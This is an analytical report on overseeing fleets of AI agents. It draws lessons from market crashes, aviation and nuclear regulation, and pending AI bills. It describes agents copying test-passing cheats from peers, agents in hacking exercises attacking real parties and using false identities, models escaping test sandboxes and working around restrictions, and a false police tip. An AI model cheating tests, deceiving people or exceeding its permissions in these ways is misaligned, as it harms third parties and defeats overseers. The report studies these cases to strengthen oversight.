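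Agents in a team could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it. People who write such instructions may not notice that they are weakening their own rule against cheating.

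Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Another agent then saw each cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of these 172 agents cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% after the addition of a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

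The label also matters, since agents copied the same cheat more often when the record listed it as accepted. Vaid thinks the label works as a kind of permission. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, but the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, this time without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later when the honest agents stayed silent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time.

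Part of that gap may have other causes, because cheating neighbours arose within the network rather than being assigned by the experimenter. The experiments with planted records don't have this weakness. The type of work also made a large difference, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Every experiment used programming problems with a faulty test, so it is hard to say how often cheating would spread among agents that pay invoices or answer customers.

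Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But the company shouldn't conclude that one developer's models are immune, because Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Peers as overseers

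Agents have to see one another's work to oversee it, but this also means they can learn cheats from one another. A good shortcut spread easily through Leavitt's circle groups, which would be a drawback if the shortcut were a cheat.

Contact between agents can make their mistakes more correlated than shared training alone does. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently, all three cheat in about one case in 3,000. If each has seen a cheat get accepted and now cheats 94% of the time, all three cheat in 83% of cases. An estimate of a group's independence may therefore be wrong as soon as the agents start working together.

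However, these agents were doing the work, not reviewing it, and Vaid did not test whether a reviewer becomes more lenient after seeing another reviewer approve something bad. Until someone tests this, the company could have its reviewers give their verdicts before they see anyone else's, which would take almost no extra effort.

Warnings from peers also reduced cheating, provided they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no label. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 12 did, and with two warnings, 2 did. A warning had much less effect once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated. In the large networks, warnings held the cheating rate to 12%, compared with 30% without them.

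The warning's placement also mattered. In the accepted record, a note above an honest agent's code had almost no effect. Of 84 agents, 78 cheated with the note and 81 without it. Agents were somewhat more likely to cheat after watching honest teammates fail. With six failures in view, 14% cheated, while none did when the record was empty. A company that wants its agents to report faulty tests should therefore avoid recording those reports as failures.

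Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and having warnings arrive before the work is accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tried it in these experiments. A warning also needs to reach someone who can act on it. Paglieri and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, observed agents that reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it spreading. In the company, such a report could go straight to a person with stop authority.

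Starting afresh between tasks also looks useful. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The company could get most of this benefit by closing each agent's conversation when a task ends, but it would lose anything useful the agent had learned and not written down.

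## Records of automated systems that act faster than their supervisors

If an agent acts once a second and a review takes ten minutes, the agent takes 600 actions during each review. More reviewers would shorten the queue, but each review would still take ten minutes. If the agent waits for a review of every action, it takes only about six actions an hour. If it waits once every 600 actions, it spends half its time waiting.

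Financial markets faced this problem years before AI companies did. Their records are unusually good because exchanges log every order and regulators can demand the logs.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, an event traders call the Flash Crash. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated it together. They published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

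A fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, it had traded partly by hand and taken account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the sale took about twenty minutes. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

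| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund company starts its selling program |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's software pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most share prices are back to sensible levels |

The fund company could have halted its program at any time, but the fall ended after a five-second pause, which the exchange had programmed to start when a chain of automatic orders threatened to push the price too far. The pause worked without anyone having to understand the crash. Investigators needed almost five months to explain it, and people still dispute the cause. The US government later alleged that a British trader's fake orders had contributed.

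Elsewhere, automatic pauses did harm. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had their own, which gave staff time to assess a sudden fall. Each pause was sensible for the individual firm, but so many firms paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers left, and a few sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They cancelled only trades at prices more than 60% away from the price a few minutes earlier, so an investor who had sold at half price had to bear the loss.

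This is a serious problem for distributed stop authority, because a stop that is safe when one firm uses it may be dangerous when a hundred use it at once, and no single firm can see that. Before the company with 1,000 AI agents lets every team halt its own agents, it should check what happens if all twenty teams do so in the same minute.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of one missed software update. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

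| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using an old trading function but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told this code when an order was complete, and doesn't retest the code |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of eight servers, and nobody checks the eighth |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | Automatic e-mails begin to report an error, and 97 arrive before the market opens |
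| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts to fill customers' orders again and again |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

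Several people could have intervened. The e-mails went to a group of staff, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool didn't show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight Capital had a $2 million position limit but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. At that rate, even a $200 million limit would have stopped the trading in under a minute and a half if it had been connected.

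The technology team searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They guessed that the new code was to blame, as recent changes often are, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began to make the same mistake as the eighth. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the team made things worse by acting on a familiar explanation.

The technicians could reach the servers and the senior staff could see the positions, so neither group was clearly better placed to find the fault. Either could have ended the losses without finding it if Knight had given them a procedure for when to disconnect from the market, but it had none. Disconnecting would have left customers' orders unfilled, and anyone who did it would have had to defend the decision alone. The chief executive had formal authority over the whole system, but nobody seems to have had authority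 over it in practice during those 45 minutes. The SEC does not identify who stopped the orders.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls the year before and concluded that they met the SEC's rules. But the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because of test data left in another system. The firm fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

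Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's view that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the failure.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A market circuit breaker halts trading when prices move past a set limit. A central body chooses the limit and the length of the halt beforehand, so nobody there has to decide anything on the day. Like a reactor's automatic shutdown, this solves the problem of supervisors having too little time to decide.

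The United States had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but they did not trip in the Flash Crash. The first breaker required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones average, which fell by about 9% at worst. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that breaker did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

Within weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. Under the first version, if any stock in the S&P 500 rose or fell by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for another five. Regulators later lowered the threshold for the first market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. A market-wide halt in shares now also halts the E-mini, so sellers can't move from one market to the other.

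A breaker trips only on the quantity it measures. In 37 of Knight's 154 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made over half the trades. A 10% price limit might have tripped in those stocks but missed most of the others, while Knight's losses continued. A limit on Knight's total position would have caught the problem directly. The company with the fleet would also need a limit on the fleet's total payments, since its $500 limit on each payment would not stop a thousand payments of $499.

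People also change their behaviour when they know where the limit is. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused its share market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days in use, and the regulator then suspended the breaker. Many observers think investors rushed to sell before the market could close, although prices were already falling for other reasons. Similarly, AI agents that learn a task ends after a certain number of errors might begin to hide errors as they approach that number.

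A circuit breaker halts a system but doesn't determine what happens next. In Chicago, buyers returned on their own after the five-second pause, but if a breaker halts an agent halfway through a job, someone has to find out what the agent did and decide whether to restart it.

### Supervisors who lose their skills

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people who take over from a failing machine may no longer know how to do its job. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Those people must watch the machine and take over when it fails, and both tasks get harder as the machine improves.

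Skills fade without practice, so someone who once ran a plant smoothly by hand becomes clumsy at it. Someone who has only been watching the plant also has to work out its current state in the middle of an emergency, which a person running it would already know. Even highly motivated people can't watch attentively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned by running it manually, which their successors would never do. The company's engineers can review an agent's code today partly because they spent years writing code themselves.

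She also raised a problem that training can't solve. If designers use a computer because it makes a decision faster and better than a person, no person can check that decision in real time by making it again. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Skills may take months or years to fade, but approval fatigue can set in during a single session, when a user who has approved one harmless request after another stops reading them closely.

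Much of the evidence comes from programming. In one cited study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who made these assumptions would have accepted the code from Vaid's cheating agents, which passed a faulty test. Developers also relied too much on agents when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

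Another study found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is poor evidence about oversight because the writers were not supervising anything, and someone who does less of a task may show less brain activity whether or not their skill has declined. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. Researchers would have to test the same people before and after several months of supervising agents to find out whether the work erodes their skill.

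Other evidence suggests that experience changes how people oversee agents rather than simply weakening their oversight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users may have replaced approval requests they had stopped reading with a form of monitoring that holds their attention. The measurements don't show whether they interrupt the right actions.

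Asking a person to review more actions can make a system less safe, because reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests and reads them all with one who has reached the three-hundredth and keeps clicking "approve". To use invented numbers, suppose the five riskiest requests contain 60% of the bad actions and a fresh reviewer stops 95% of those, which is 57% of all bad actions. If 300 requests contain 95% of the bad actions but a tired reviewer stops only 40% of those, the reviewer stops 38% of all bad actions. The best number of requests depends on how well the filter ranks them by risk and how quickly people tire.

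Managers may not notice when agents start to outpace their reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

Tired reviewers could also make the agents worse, because developers often train models on people's approvals. If reviewers approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more of it, and reviewers will have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but do not measure it.

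They propose many remedies, including these:

- reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation
- software checks whatever needs no judgement, and people review a finished batch of work instead of every step
- reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI
- reviewers take breaks, swap tasks and gain nothing personally from an approval
- managers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them

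The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches measures attention directly, but the estimate is imprecise unless many errors are planted. A reviewer who misses 14% of errors still has about a 5% chance of catching twenty in a row. Managers could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people can game it, for instance by leaving a request open for a minute before approving it.

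Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while its plan is still unfolding. Users seem most likely to adapt where mistakes show up quickly, as with code that crashes, and least likely where mistakes stay hidden for months.

Others hope that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Even if they eventually do, the period before then could be especially risky by Bainbridge's argument, because the agents would fail too rarely for their supervisors to stay in practice. Laws that require human oversight set out what supervisors must be able to do, but Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules do little to establish whether anyone can do it at every decision.

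### Agents on the open internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. Staff allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

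The actions began on 25 July. About three days later, on the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began to read the agent's records within minutes and ended every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and admits that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

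Outsiders had already prevented some of the damage. A human maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. They could judge the code they saw, but they could not stop the agent from trying something else. AISI could stop the agent but did not yet know anything was wrong, and the outsiders could not know whom to warn because the agent used false names.

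The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI had walled off the test machines from its other systems, but the open internet still connected one run to the next. This is the type of unplanned connection that Perrow had in mind. Because the runs were not independent, ten out of 122 is a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would occur.

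In an October follow-up, AISI replayed the scenario to examine the causes. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Limiting what the agent can reach therefore looks more dependable than giving it an instruction.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission during Anthropic's own tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. All four tests came from the same outside partner, which makes this a common-cause failure.

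Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case, from January. Staff discovered the omission in August while preparing records for review by METR, an independent evaluator.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. People would have needed about 150 working years to read these at two minutes each, so Anthropic had little alternative to using AI. But a model may overlook the same things in another model's behaviour that it would overlook in its own. The scan found the four known cases again and nothing else as severe. This is only mildly reassuring, because a scan that misses half of all such cases would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

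Anthropic has since added a safeguard similar to a circuit breaker. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. The agent can no longer take another 600 actions during a ten-minute human review, provided the classifier detects the danger.

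Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

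On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

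A single action caused the damage here, so even a very fast review afterwards could not have prevented it. The people who set up the task were best placed to prevent the damage, by barring the model from submitting forms on real websites. Once the tip had been sent, the police could investigate its content, but only Anthropic had the records to show that a model had written it, so a quick phone call from Anthropic would have helped the police more than any new police power.

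### What published incidents leave out

An organisation that never searched its transcripts would have no incidents to report and might look safer than Anthropic, just as a hospital unit that hides its errors can look safer than one that reports them. AISI's incident came to light because an agent's unusual traffic set off a general alarm. An agent that did equally serious things through ordinary web traffic might have gone unnoticed.

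As in the nuclear archives, these records tend to leave out successful oversight, whether a team member or a central office prevented the problem. Published cases can therefore show how oversight fails, but not which arrangement fails more often.

The organisations also decide how much to reveal. Anthropic withheld the names of those affected in the October cases and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the missing details outsiders can't check whether somebody at an affected agency noticed first. Anthropic also assessed the severity of its own incidents. AISI plans a third-party review of its incident by METR, which could examine records that the public can't see.

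## Regulatory practice: dividing oversight between governments, developers and outsiders

People outside an AI company often learn that one of its systems has gone wrong only when the company tells them. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without permission. Armitage (2026) reports in *Physicians for AI Safety* that the agent repeatedly got around blocks and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its models' behaviour. It told the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox.

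A regulator can demand records and punish companies that break the rules, but it needs to know which records to ask for and what they mean. The developer has the logs and the engineers who built the model, and it can usually pay engineers more than a government can. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the regulator has formal authority while the developer has much of the real authority.

Two American industries have dealt with this problem for decades. In aviation, the regulator lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In nuclear power, operators inspect each other, and the government also inspects them.

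### Boeing's employees as representatives of the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of aircraft before American airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates some of the work. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, who check designs against federal rules and approve many of them for the FAA. Boeing paid the people in its unit and managed their careers, but they were supposed to act in the FAA's interest. Around the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

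The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. In Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

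According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing had argued to regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. But the system worked differently in the MAX, and pilots did not learn about the differences.

A panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported in October 2019 that separate groups of FAA staff had received only fragments of information about MCAS. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA's engineers had reviewed only the earlier, weaker version.

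The transportation committee of the House of Representatives published its own findings in September 2020. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

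These findings are good evidence that delegation can fail when the reviewer's employer wants a particular answer. But delegation wasn't the only problem. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft but let them keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

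Regulators elsewhere had mostly relied on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, so they all missed the same flaw. They acted more independently after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Because several authorities could each ground it, passengers were probably at risk for less time.

Congress kept delegation and tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the Act:

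- the FAA approves each new member of a manufacturer's unit and gives members an adviser at the agency
- managers who interfere with a member's work for the FAA face penalties
- manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command
- the FAA has to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features

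An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against members of its unit, but some remained, for instance through decisions about pay. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a MAX in flight because bolts were missing. This was a manufacturing failure, so it is a poor test of reforms aimed mainly at design. The FAA responded by capping the number of MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. The cap gave Boeing a strong reason to improve without requiring the FAA to understand every fault in the factory.

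The company with 1,000 AI agents could easily repeat the weakness in Boeing's arrangement if each of its twenty teams appoints one of its own members to approve agents for the safety office. That person's bonus and promotion should not depend on the team's manager.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. Unlike many government inspectors, these staff have recently done the jobs they are inspecting. The team watches people at work for a couple of weeks and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

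INPO cannot fine a company or close its plant, so it relies on embarrassment and insurance costs. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private annual meeting. The industry's insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that the companies accept this because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. They also have a financial reason, because federal law requires the other operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

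INPO also depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close plants. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO told the plant's owner that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the owner's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once a government order was costing the company money.

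American nuclear plants performed better after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, and plants ran for a much larger share of the time. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the NRC tightened its rules in the same period, operators gained experience, and stronger companies bought weaker ones' plants. Every American operator also joined INPO, so researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison.

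Peer inspectors can miss what everyone else in their industry misses. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had caught it. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages frankness but makes it hard for outsiders to judge the inspectors.

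AI companies have begun to ask for cooperation a little like INPO's. A bill described by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) would cover companies that share safety information or agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models. They could do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and would have to give written notice before delaying or limiting a release. But nuclear operators in 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a visiting inspector rarely worked for a competitor. An engineer from one AI company who inspected another could learn secrets worth billions of dollars.

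### Several centres of authority

Governance of aviation and nuclear power is partly polycentric, meaning that several independent bodies share authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied such arrangements for much of her career. In the 1970s, when many reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones, Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods. Smaller departments generally did as well as large ones, or better, at patrolling and answering calls, because patrol officers benefit from knowing the streets. Large units had an advantage in a few services, such as crime laboratories, which need expensive equipment that many departments can share.

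Her findings support giving each task to a centre of suitable size. Several centres can also try different rules and copy whatever works. If one fails, others may still act, as China did with the MAX.

English hospitals are an example of divided oversight of individual decisions. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) point out in *'Team-in-the-loop'* that a doctor's colleagues question a diagnosis, a named consultant is responsible for the patient, professional bodies control who may practise, and courts decide who is liable for negligence. A hospital that puts one person in charge of checking an AI system's diagnoses would use only a small part of this structure. Morgan and colleagues also warn that if AI takes over the tasks junior doctors learn from, fewer senior doctors may later be able to oversee it. They propose oversight by teams as a direction for research and have not measured whether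 it makes patients safer.

Polycentric governance also has serious weaknesses. The first is that a danger can go unaddressed because no centre takes responsibility for it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) favours a polycentric system for AI, but it describes privacy, product safety, competition and national security rules that cover AI separately, with no shared account of who is responsible for what. Each agency can then reasonably say that a problem belongs to another.

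Companies may also choose the most lenient overseer. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being gentle. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office.

Independent centres can be slow to act together in a crisis. In the spring of 2020, American states bid against each other for scarce ventilators and masks, which raised prices without increasing supply in the short run. Police patrols seldom have this problem, because a burglary in one suburb does not usually cause burglaries in the next. Ostrom's evidence is therefore most relevant to AI failures that stay local.

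Agents that cross organisational boundaries may have to be overseen from several centres. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet, where nobody governs the whole. The company can halt its own 1,000 agents, but not a supplier's agent that one of them is negotiating with. Its contract with the supplier could include a right to suspend the exchange, but that would not help with a stranger's agent.

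### Three American bills

The main American proposals as of early December 2026 combine central and distributed oversight in different ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which Congress has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

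| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government may block dangerous models | Developers need approval before each release | Commerce Secretary may block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
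| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Other features | No binding federal safety standards | Licensing of advanced models | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended harm to third parties |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

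Independent verification spreads the work of testing, and it may be easier to update than rules in a statute. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the original bill for licensing organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, instead of fixing technical standards in law. But under the version introduced in July 2026, each very large developer would have to retain one of these organisations. If the developer can also choose and replace its verifier, the verifier will have some of the same reasons to be lenient as Boeing's employees had. Licensing helps only if the regulator is willing to withdraw a verifier's licence.

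Government evaluators avoid that conflict, but the government would have to hire people who understand the models. Either way, outsiders need reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that the evaluation methods and certified assessors did not yet exist. The White House has nevertheless given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, a deadline they can meet by hiring auditors who don't know what to look for.

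The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made a developer's duties depend on its size. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to report serious incidents. Only companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, perhaps five in all, would have needed a verification organisation. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, one violation lasting all year could cost $365 million, or about 7% of revenue, but a much richer company might treat the same penalty as a business expense.

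The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in force. This is a considerable change from the July bill, which set uniform national standards to avoid what its sponsors called a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A separate Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs calling the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". State laws would then provide some protection if the federal regulator were weak or slow, but developers would have to follow several sets of rules, which would burden small companies more than large ones.

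In the meantime, the government has relied partly on informal pressure. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that when the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model, it had no specific legal power to block the model's release. A company may comply with such a request because it wants government contracts, but it doesn't know what evidence would change the decision and has no clear way to appeal.

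### Europe's oversight duty and international commitments

The European Union's AI Act, which contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight, divides responsibility between the developers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires developers to design each system so that people can understand its limits, notice problems, override its output and stop it. The organisations using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

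The duty is not yet in force. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that in June 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain products and listed uses such as education and the administration of justice, and they point out that a system does not fall within it just because it is an agent. The company's agents, which write code, answer customers and pay invoices, might therefore fall outside it.

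Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach ill-suited to agents because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They describe an agent that ran a vending machine at Anthropic's offices. It performed much better in a second trial there, with a better model and another agent acting as its chief executive, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices. Its good record in one setting was poor evidence of how it would perform in another, as was also the case when Boeing moved a system from a tanker to an airliner.

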